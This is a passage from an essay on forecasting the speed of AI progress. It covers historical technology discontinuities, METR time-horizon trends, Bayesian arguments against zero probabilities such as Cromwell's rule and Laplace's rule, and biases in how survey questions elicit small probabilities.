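A forecaster who gives AI a near-zero chance of a ten-year jump within a decade is well below the 6% in the table, and needs a reason to think AI progresses more smoothly than these technologies did. Over the next two years, though, the same rate implies only a 1.2% chance, or about 0.2% for large and robust jumps, so near-zero forecasts for the next few years could easily be right.

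### Why AI may have a lower rate

AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound because of how it chose the trends. Sceptics can also point out that most of its jumps were in features such as the size of a ship, which people can push to an extreme by sacrificing other things. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was enormous but lost money for years. The 16 trends in product features had an average of two large jumps each, while the six trends in how well products did their main job had none. Neither of the two AI trends, in image recognition and chess, had a jump of more than ten years.

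These samples are very small. Even if 39% of all performance trends contained a large jump, a random sample of six trends would have a 5% chance of containing none.

A stronger reason to expect few jumps in AI by this definition is that AI already moves so fast. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, has doubled about every seven months. A jump of ten years would multiply it by about 145,000, for example from five hours to more than 350 years of full-time work. One of Sempere's commenters made a similar calculation when discussing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The commenter calculated that if a secret project had spent $1 trillion when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million, it would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

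A near-zero forecast for a ten-year jump in AI is therefore easy to defend, but it hardly addresses what people worry about, to which the history of changes in pace is more relevant. Grace found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. The airspeed record, for example, went from rising by 16 miles per hour a year to rising by 129. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and the selection problem applies here too. But even if selection inflated the rate of 15 in 38 a lot, changes of pace would still not be rare.

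### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 the AI researcher Jason Wei and his colleagues thought they had found another kind of jump. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that large models had and small ones lacked, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. On some arithmetic problems, scores stayed close to zero until models reached a certain size, then rose steeply.

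Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric explained most of this. On one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposedly sudden abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the improvement became smooth.

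Suppose an answer has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten steps, a model that gets 50% of steps right answers correctly only 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that such a change can happen without a sudden change in the model, and forecasters who can measure *p* may be able to predict it. But users often need the whole answer to be right, and for them the change is still sudden, much as it was for transatlantic passengers in 1919. Both papers compared models of different sizes rather than models released over time, and steep improvement with size becomes a jump in AI progress only if developers skip the sizes in between.

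### Whether AI has jumped

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is based on tasks that a model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that this horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025, and saw no very large jumps.

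A more sudden gain followed early in 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. That increase is 1.26 doublings, which would have taken almost nine months at the long-run rate of one doubling every 210 days. The new model was therefore about six months ahead of the long-run trend, or three months ahead of the faster trend of 2025. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that extends from slightly behind the long-run trend to about two years ahead of it.

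The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks that take people two minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has constant-size units like degrees Celsius, so none can show how big a leap a new model was. Converting gains into years doesn't solve this, because crossing an unusually easy stretch of the scale will still look like a jump.

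Estimates of the pace of progress are more reliable than any single model's score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models lag on tasks that need judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

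Broader indices show that progress has sped up. Epoch AI dated one acceleration to April 2024, and METR found another at Anthropic from October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have since grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress in one, which puts it roughly a year ahead of its old trend. Across all developers, progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence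 that METR found most informative.

The most dramatic benchmark result is on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). There was no earlier trend for this score to jump ahead of, and steady progress could have produced it. If the problems' difficulty follows a bell curve and AI's ability rises by the same amount each month, a score can go from practically zero to 5% in 14 months, then from 5% to 97.6% in the next 14.

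The mathematics of autumn 2026 looks more like a jump. AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, about ten weeks apart. Mathematicians had solved one in the 26 years since the prize began. At that rate, two solutions are 52 years of progress, so by AI Impacts' formula this is a discontinuity of about 50 years. It would probably not count as robust, because one earlier solution is too few to establish a trend. Solving a famous problem also means crossing a threshold, as flying across the Atlantic does, so AI's ability may have risen quite smoothly until it was enough for both.

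### Earlier than expected or ahead of the trend

A result can beat the forecasts without beating the trend, as the Olympiad medal did.

| Result | Compared with forecasts | Compared with the measured trend |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal, July 2025 | Superforecasters had given it 2.3% | Incremental, in Epoch AI's view |
| Time horizon of 12 hours, early 2026 | Faster than Cotra expected | About six months ahead, with wide uncertainty |
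| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 94% overall, when Todd had expected 32% by the end of the year | No long trend to compare it with |
| Two Millennium Prize Problems, autumn 2026 | Years before the Metaculus estimates | About 50 years ahead, based on one earlier solution |

Forecasters who were wrong about the trend should expect faster progress from now on, which raises their probability for every future milestone. If AI made a real jump above the trend, they would also have reason to widen their forecasts. So far the evidence for expecting faster progress is much stronger than the evidence for widening forecasts. On the measures with long enough records, AI has been months or perhaps a year or two ahead of its old trends, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity.

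A faster trend may also fall short of a self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Anthropic's progress sped up while computing power kept growing at the same rate, which contradicts the view that more research labour is useless without more computing power. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. Some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which Davidson takes as slight evidence that research effort yields more progress than previously thought.

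## The Bayesian argument against a probability of zero

A forecaster who has never seen a jump in AI progress still has a reason not to put its chance at zero. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, and it takes a great deal of evidence to raise a tiny one substantially.

### Why zero stays at zero

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. If *H* is a hypothesis, such as "AI progress will jump within two years", and *E* is new evidence, then

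P(*H*|*E*) / P(not *H*|*E*) = P(*H*) / P(not *H*) × P(*E*|*H*) / P(*E*|not *H*)

P(*H*|*E*) means the probability of *H* given *E*. The new odds of *H* are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if *H* is true than if it is false.

If the old odds are zero, the new odds are zero too, whatever the likelihood ratio. We can also prove this without odds. *H* and *E* can't be more probable than *H*, so if P(*H*) is zero, P(*H* and *E*) is zero. P(*H*|*E*) is P(*H* and *E*) divided by P(*E*), so it is also zero whenever P(*E*) is positive.

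The table shows what happens to other starting points when evidence arrives that is 100 times likelier if a jump is coming.

| Probability before | After one such piece of evidence | After two independent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| One in a million | 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A likelihood ratio of 100 is strong evidence. A ratio of only about 19 would have justified the market's leap on P versus NP after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and even that was probably too much. Someone who starts at one in a million would therefore still dismiss a jump after the first clear signs of one. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point using logarithms. A probability of zero has log odds of minus infinity, so only infinitely strong evidence could change it.

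A tiny probability can be reasonable. Someone who holds one of ten million lottery tickets has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. If the published winning number matches theirs, they can still conclude that they won, because a match is millions of times more likely if they won than if they didn't. Evidence about the future of AI is rarely that strong.

### Cromwell's rule

In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed an addition to the basic rules of probability: when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the Church of Scotland in a 1650 letter to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

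Lindley made an exception for logic. A long, accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of π, and every other value for that digit then gets a probability of zero. Few forecasts can be settled by logic. Even the Clay Institute's two-year waiting period justified only a very low forecast for a prize by 2027, not zero, because the institute could change the rule.

A forecaster can also break Cromwell's rule without giving any outcome a probability of zero. In one of Lindley's examples, a scientist is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from a fair coin. Every sequence has a positive probability, but after 100 zeros in a row the scientist still gives another zero a 50% chance, because every other bias had zero probability from the start. Allowing for an unknown bias solves this problem, but the scientist will still give a one about a 50% chance each time if the sequence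 alternates perfectly between ones and zeros. Similarly, a forecaster who is certain that AI progress has a constant average rate will attribute any acceleration to chance.

Lindley advises working with a simple model but keeping some probability for others, and giving the model up when the data become too surprising. Confidence in one's own calibration can't replace these precautions, because the scientist with the fair coin also expects to be perfectly calibrated. By the scientist's own probabilities, a long run of zeros will almost certainly not happen.

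A probability of zero also prevents evidence from settling disagreements. Suppose one forecaster gives a jump 0.5% and another gives it 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of a jump would bring them to 83% and 99.6%. If the first forecaster had started at zero, the same evidence would leave them at zero and 99.6%, further apart than before.

### Three arguments for regularity

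Philosophers have tried to show that giving zero to something possible is irrational, not merely unwise. They call this principle regularity: a rational person gives zero only to what they are certain is impossible. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, examines several arguments for it and rejects them all. One concerns learning:

1. If something is possible, there is some evidence that would make a reasonable person confident of it.
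2. A reasonable person updates by Bayes' rule.
3. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero.
4. So a reasonable person gives zero to nothing that is possible.

The philosopher David Lewis made this argument in 1980, writing that anyone who started with such zeros "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Easwaran replies that the third premise can fail if the evidence itself had a probability of zero. The usual formula then divides by zero, but other definitions of conditional probability, such as Karl Popper's, still give an answer, which can be high. This reply is fair in general but doesn't help an AI forecaster much, because evidence of a jump would be things like benchmark scores and growth figures, which had some positive probability all along.

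The logarithmic score provides a second argument, because a forecaster who gives zero to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. If a forecaster thinks the event has any chance, the expected penalty for saying zero is infinite too. But someone who believes the chance is zero expects no penalty, so this argument works only against people who believe in a small chance and round it down. It also depends on the scoring rule, since the penalty under the Brier score never exceeds 1.

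A third argument is about betting. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony both published versions of it in 1955. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Kemeny called the requirement "strict fairness", and it later became known as strict coherence. It goes as follows:

1. A rational person considers a bet fair if its price equals the probability times the payout.
2. So someone who gives an event zero considers it fair to sell, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the event happens.
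3. If the event is possible, the seller might lose $1 and can't gain anything.
4. No rational person considers such a deal fair.
5. So no rational person gives zero to a possible event.

A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and philosophers use it to show that probabilities must add up correctly. Here a loss is only possible, so *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this an "almost-Dutch Book". Easwaran rejects the first premise. A person can value the bet at exactly zero and still refuse to sell it, knowing that they might lose and can't win. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works without that premise, because adjusting the prices slightly still leaves a guaranteed loss.

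Easwaran's reply shows that someone who assigns an event zero probability can still act sensibly, provided they remember that the event is possible. But readers of a published forecast see only the number, so they can't tell whether the forecaster considered the event impossible or just not worth counting.

### Cases where some possibilities must get zero

Regularity can fail when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. It could land heads every time, but the probability of this is at most 1/2ⁿ for every *n*, so it must be zero.

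Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson's *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007) argues that the probability of all heads is zero even if infinitesimals are allowed. Let *p* be the probability that every toss in an endless series of fair coin tosses lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has probability ½, and so must all the later ones. The later tosses are also an endless series, so the probability that they all land heads should be *p* too. Then *p* = *p*/2, so *p* must be zero.

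Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that if we use infinitesimals, we should keep regularity and give up the assumption that an endless series of tosses has the same probability of all heads after we remove the first one. The dispute continues in Thong (2025), *Not staying regular?*, which finds a contradiction among four plausible claims about rational belief, including one about a lottery over all the whole numbers.

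Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that regularity also conflicts with the standard theory of rational decisions. One problem is that some conceivable hypotheses involve an infinite reward. If each has a positive probability, every option has an infinite or undefined expected value, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

Another objection, from Greco's *Humility and Complexity* (2025), is that only an ideal reasoner could hold a probability for every coherent possibility. Poker players consider which of the 52 cards their opponents might hold, but not whether someone has slipped in a "countess of clovers". The probabilities in their model add up to 1 without that card, so in effect they give it a probability of zero. Exact updating also becomes unmanageable as the number of possibilities grows. Greco concludes that being open-minded means being ready to replace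 your model when something unexpected happens, rather than avoiding all zeros.

Lindley's original rule for finite quantities still applies to a jump in AI, because METR's question about a threefold speed-up has only two answers, yes and no. A forecaster who considers every possible size of jump may have to give zero to a jump of *exactly* 12.5 years, but not to a jump of ten years or more. A forecaster also doesn't need an enormous list of possibilities to answer a question that somebody has already asked. Greco's argument does explain how a sensible forecaster can end up with a zero by accident, as seismologists did when they capped their models below magnitude 9, but the forecaster no longer has that excuse once someone points out the missing possibility.

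### Allowing for a wrong model

Many low forecasts come from a model or a chain of reasoning that could itself be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. If *X* is the event, then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|model right) × P(model right) + P(*X*|model wrong) × P(model wrong)

Suppose a model gives a jump in AI progress a 0.01% chance. You trust the model 90%, and if it turned out to be wrong, you would give a jump 10%. The total is

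0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01009, or about 1%

This is 100 times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model's figure were exactly zero, the total would still be 1%.

Lindley had used the same formula in 1980 to reach a reassuring conclusion. If a model has only a 1% chance of being wrong, relying on it can't change any probability by more than one percentage point. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of 40%, but it can make a forecast of 0.01% a hundred times too low.

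Ord and colleagues developed the argument for physics experiments that critics feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for one particle collider put the risk at less than two in a billion per year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole analysis had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Two researchers did notice a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the analysis assumed, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

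Physicists have given much smaller figures too. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The paper objects that the probability of the estimate being wrong is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a small number by itself.

Errors can occur in the calculations, in the model, or in the theory behind it. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Errors of theory are harder to find. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.

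Doubt about a model can also lower a forecast. At Parkfield, the official forecast put the chance of an earthquake by 1993 at 95%, while a model of random timing put it at about 30%. Someone who was 70% confident in the official model, and would otherwise have used the random one, should have said 75.5%. Accounting for this doubt raises very low forecasts only because almost any alternative is higher.

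### Where the 10% comes from

The weak point in the example is the 10% chance of a jump if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that this is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. The table shows how much the total probability of a jump depends on this estimate when the model's probability is 0.01%.

| Chance of a jump if the model is wrong | Total if you trust the model 99% | Total if you trust it 90% | Total if you trust it 50% |
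|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011% | 0.019% | 0.055% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although the model's figure is the same throughout. Anyone who dislikes a low forecast can therefore raise it by choosing a larger number for the left-hand column.

A model that predicts steady AI progress could be wrong because progress is about to slow down, so doubting the model doesn't by itself make a jump likely. A forecaster can do better by listing the ways the model might fail and giving a probability to each. Suppose feedback from AI research would account for 30% of failures, a shortage of chips or money for 50%, and bad measurements for 20%. If the chance of a threefold speed-up in these cases is 30%, 0.1% and 5% respectively, the weighted average is about 10%. If feedback accounted for only 3%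 of failures and shortages for 77%, the average would be about 2%, and the total in the example would fall from 1% to 0.2%.

These numbers are invented, but they replace a vague doubt with a question about feedback, on which there is some evidence. METR estimates that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which makes 3% hard to defend. The collider's critics had no comparable evidence, since no experiment had shown even a small version of the disaster they feared.

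Forecasters also have to avoid making the same correction twice. If someone has already raised 0.01% to 1% and keeps applying the formula with the same numbers, they will get 1.9%, then 2.7%, and eventually approach 10% without having learned anything. The correction suits a figure that comes straight from one model much better than it suits the superforecasters' 8% for a threefold speed-up, because people who forecast by judgment have probably already allowed for some of their doubts.

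More evidence for a low probability can shrink the correction for model error. If two independent arguments both show that a jump is very unlikely, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the chance of a jump is 10% when both are wrong, model error adds only 0.1 percentage points. Physicists used three successive arguments of this kind to show that black holes at the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. But arguments that AI progress will stay smooth often share an assumption, for example that computing power will remain the bottleneck, so they may all be wrong for the same reason.

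Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. In their main example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and allowing for errors raises this to one in a million. Even if their method had a 90% chance of being wrong, the weighted average of the two estimates would be about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's figure.

### An event that has never happened

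A forecaster without a model might start from how often an event has happened in the past. If it has never happened, that frequency is zero, which is a poor estimate when the record is short. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives the example of a new medical agent that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the risk, but a doctor choosing between two drugs also needs a best estimate.

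The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to calculate one. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of producing the event, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. After *n* trials without the event, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average value of *p* is then

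∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession. For the 167 patients it gives 1/169, or about 0.6%. The chance that the event happens at least once in the next *k* trials is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

The answer for AI depends on which trials we count. The table assumes that no jump has happened so far.

| Trials without a jump | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
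|---|---|---|
| 14 years of deep learning | 6.3% | 40% |
| The same period in months (168) | 6.6% | 42% |
| 70 years since AI research began in 1956 | 1.4% | 12% |

The result here depends heavily on the starting date and only slightly on whether a trial is a year or a month. The length of a trial matters much more when the record is short. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to the chance that researchers would have built artificial general intelligence within their first ten years. That chance is 91% if a trial lasts a year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month.

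These absurd figures come from Laplace's starting assumption, which gives even the first trial a 50% chance of success, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", based on how long other ambitious technologies took. In the simplest version, if this probability is 1/*N*, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and yearly trials from 1956, Davidson got a 4% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Davidson's central estimate, which also counted research effort and computing power as trials, was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

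Those estimates were only a starting point because they deliberately left out how capable AI already was, and AI has improved enormously since 2021. The same method can still be used to estimate the chance of a jump. AI Impacts' data suggest a yearly chance of about 0.6%, or 1 in 167, for a jump of more than ten years' progress. After 14 years without one, this falls only to 1 in 181, and the chance over the next ten years is about 5%. Laplace's rule gave 40% from the same 14 years. The record is too short to show which figure is better, so the estimate depends mostly on what the forecaster believed about technology before looking at AI.

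### What the argument leaves open

Cromwell's rule forbids giving a jump a probability of zero, but it allows 10⁻⁴⁰, 0.1% or 20%. To choose between the last two, we need evidence about AI, other technologies and the forecasters themselves.

Applying the same caution to every imaginable event would also break the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster lists 150 mutually exclusive ways the next decade of AI could turn out and gives each at least 1% in case the model is wrong. The total is then at least 150%, but it can't exceed 100%. If the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, that 10% must be divided among a jump, a collapse in investment, a worldwide ban and everything else the model left out. To raise the probability of one of these, the forecaster has to lower another or trust the model less.

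The probabilities of events that can happen together may add up to more than 100%. But if a forecaster gives 1,000 strange events of this kind a 1% chance each and none happens, a 1% minimum is probably too high for them as well.

Another worry arises when the stakes are huge. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward. Cromwell's rule forbids dismissing the promise by giving it a probability of zero. But at any fixed positive probability, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good deal. By similar reasoning, a tiny chance of catastrophe could justify banning almost anything.

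Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of a way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. This shows why a remote possibility with no known mechanism needn't affect a decision. The same reasoning doesn't work for AI, because people can describe how feedback might speed up research.

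*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the median expert's 3% for extinction by 2100, and arguably of the superforecasters' 0.38%, since people routinely insure against smaller risks. But the reply depends on those estimates being roughly right. It isn't available to someone whose only reason to worry about a jump is that its probability can't be zero. The same reasoning would let a stranger talk them out of their wallet by promising a large enough reward, however unlikely, which is the problem known as Pascal's mugging.

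## Better ways to ask about the speed of AI takeoff

Cromwell's rule excludes a probability of zero, but the number a forecaster gives instead depends heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey, changing the format cut the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Most of these effects have a remedy, but several of the remedies can push a small probability too high.

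### Percentages and odds

The 2022 tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, then ran a follow-up with people from the same sample. In the first survey, they asked for percentages. In the second, they showed people ten examples of odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". Readers discussed the results under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

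| Event by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People who are guessing rarely write a percentage with several decimal places, so the first format probably pushed answers up. The examples in the second survey may have pushed them down. Because the format and the examples changed together, we can't separate their effects. Readers suggested separating them by pairing percentages with examples of rare events, and odds with examples of common ones, such as rolling a five.

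An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, their 0.38% estimate for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 160,000.

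Odds aren't necessarily accurate either, as Fischhoff's experiments showed. They make it easy to write an extreme number, and percentages make it hard.

A comment on the post by Morris suggests a compromise. People first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down, so they can give 0.3% as easily as 3%. The choices should be as detailed near 100% as near zero. One survey about AI and extinction offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, and a critic objected that this made low answers look normal.

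People can also compare an event with one whose probability is known, such as tossing seven heads in a row (1 in 128) or ten in a row (1 in 1,024). Coin tosses are easier to check than lightning, which Morris mentions, because few people know how likely lightning is to strike them.

*PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a collection of survey tools, turns the comparison into a series of choices between $10 if the event happens and $10 with a stated probability, which rises from row to row. Someone who prefers to bet on the event over a 0.1% lottery, but prefers a 1% lottery to the event, thinks its chance is between 0.1% and 1%. The toolbox's rows run from 0% to 100%, so a questionnaire about rare events would need extra rows below 1%.

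In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute promised to find out which of these methods work. It planned to check whether top forecasters' tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. It doesn't appear to have published the results. In March 2026 its research page gave most prominence to LEAP, studies of the 2022 tournament and biosecurity, and a benchmark of AI forecasters, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Alexander reports that the institute now uses Freeciv, a strategy game, to study other kinds of forecast. The game would suit the promised work too, because researchers can replay a saved game thousands of times and count how often something rare happens.

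Even when a question is well designed, a single probability doesn't show how much of it comes from ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes reporting two figures, called belief and plausibility. Suppose a die has a star on one face and no star on two others, and nobody has seen the remaining three. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, but the plausibility is 4/6 because all three unseen faces could have stars. A forecaster could similarly report a belief of 1% and a plausibility of 30% for an AI takeoff. This is a more honest way to express uncertainty than a single 5%, but it is harder to score and gives decision-makers less guidance.

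### Listing the ways something could happen

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why the description of an event changes its judged probability. People compare how much support they can think of for a description *A* and for its alternative *B*:

P(*A* rather than *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

The support *s* depends on how an event is described. Naming the ways the same event could happen raises its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

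Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students what share of American deaths had various causes. Some judged a whole category, and others judged its parts.

| Category | Judged as a whole | Sum of its parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Listing the parts raised both estimates. The estimate for natural causes had been too low, so it became more accurate, but the estimate for unnatural causes became much less accurate. Forecasters will likewise give a higher estimate when a questionnaire lists five routes to an AI takeoff than when it just asks about a takeoff, whether or not their answer to the simpler question was too low.

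Leaving possibilities out can cause an equally large error. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and people gave "all other problems" a 7.8% share. Another group saw the diagram with several branches removed. That group's share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing reasons, but it rose only to 14%. Forecasters who are shown a detailed account of steady AI progress, with everything else under "other", are likely to give "other" a low number.

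A fair question therefore describes the reasons for and against a takeoff in similar detail. This doesn't guarantee accuracy, since describing either outcome in detail can still make it seem more likely than it is. After imagining several scenarios in detail, Tetlock's experts assigned probabilities that added up to well over 100% to a set of mutually exclusive futures.

Listing routes can also lower an estimate if each route comes with its own small probability. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported this "unlikelihood effect" in 2022. If an outcome can happen in seven mutually exclusive ways, each with a chance of about 8%, its total chance is 58%, but people who average the figures will put it at about 8%. Later researchers noticed that in several of the experiments, the people who saw the separate figures did not have the total in front of them while making their judgment. Forecasters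 who break a takeoff into routes should therefore always see the sum.

### Dividing the range of outcomes

When a questionnaire divides the possible outcomes into ranges, people's probability estimates are biased towards giving each range an equal probability. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found this bias, called "partition dependence", in five studies published in 2005. It was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

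We can describe the drift as a weighted average of the probability a person really assigns to a range and an equal share, 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of ranges. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 1% chance that effective compute will grow more than 27-fold next year, and gives the equal share a weight of 20%.

| Form of the question | Stated chance of more than 27-fold growth |
|---|---|
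| One of ten ranges | 2.8% |
| One of five ranges | 4.8% |
| Yes or no | 10.8% |
| Five of ten ranges are above 27 | 10.8% |

The choice of ranges on a form can thus roughly quadruple the answer even when respondents' beliefs stay the same. The same bias may have contributed to the zeros in surveys of economists, whose forms put extreme falls in output inside a single open-ended range. Researchers can measure the bias by giving random halves of a panel different ranges and comparing the total probability each half assigns above the same threshold.

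Partition dependence can also be useful, because it makes people spread their probability more widely. In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge introduced a method called SPIES ("subjective probability interval estimates"). They divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals, asked people for a probability for each, and made the probabilities add up to 100%. They calculated a 90% interval from the answers.

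| Subject | Ordinary 90% intervals that contained the answer | SPIES intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | About 30% | About 74% |
| Dates of historical events | 54% | 77% |

The SPIES intervals still missed the true value too often, but the method removed much of the overprecision. People who had used it also gave wider intervals when they went back to the ordinary format. Haran and colleagues think SPIES works because people have to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore.

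But in ten later studies, published in 2022, Beidi Hu and Joseph Simmons asked people to predict sports results or other people's preferences and then say how confident they were. Giving a probability to every outcome first usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a single prediction, while Haran and colleagues measured the width of intervals, so both results could be right. For a takeoff, SPIES at least makes the forecaster assign a probability to the extreme range, though that probability may not be accurate.

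### The tail that quartiles leave out

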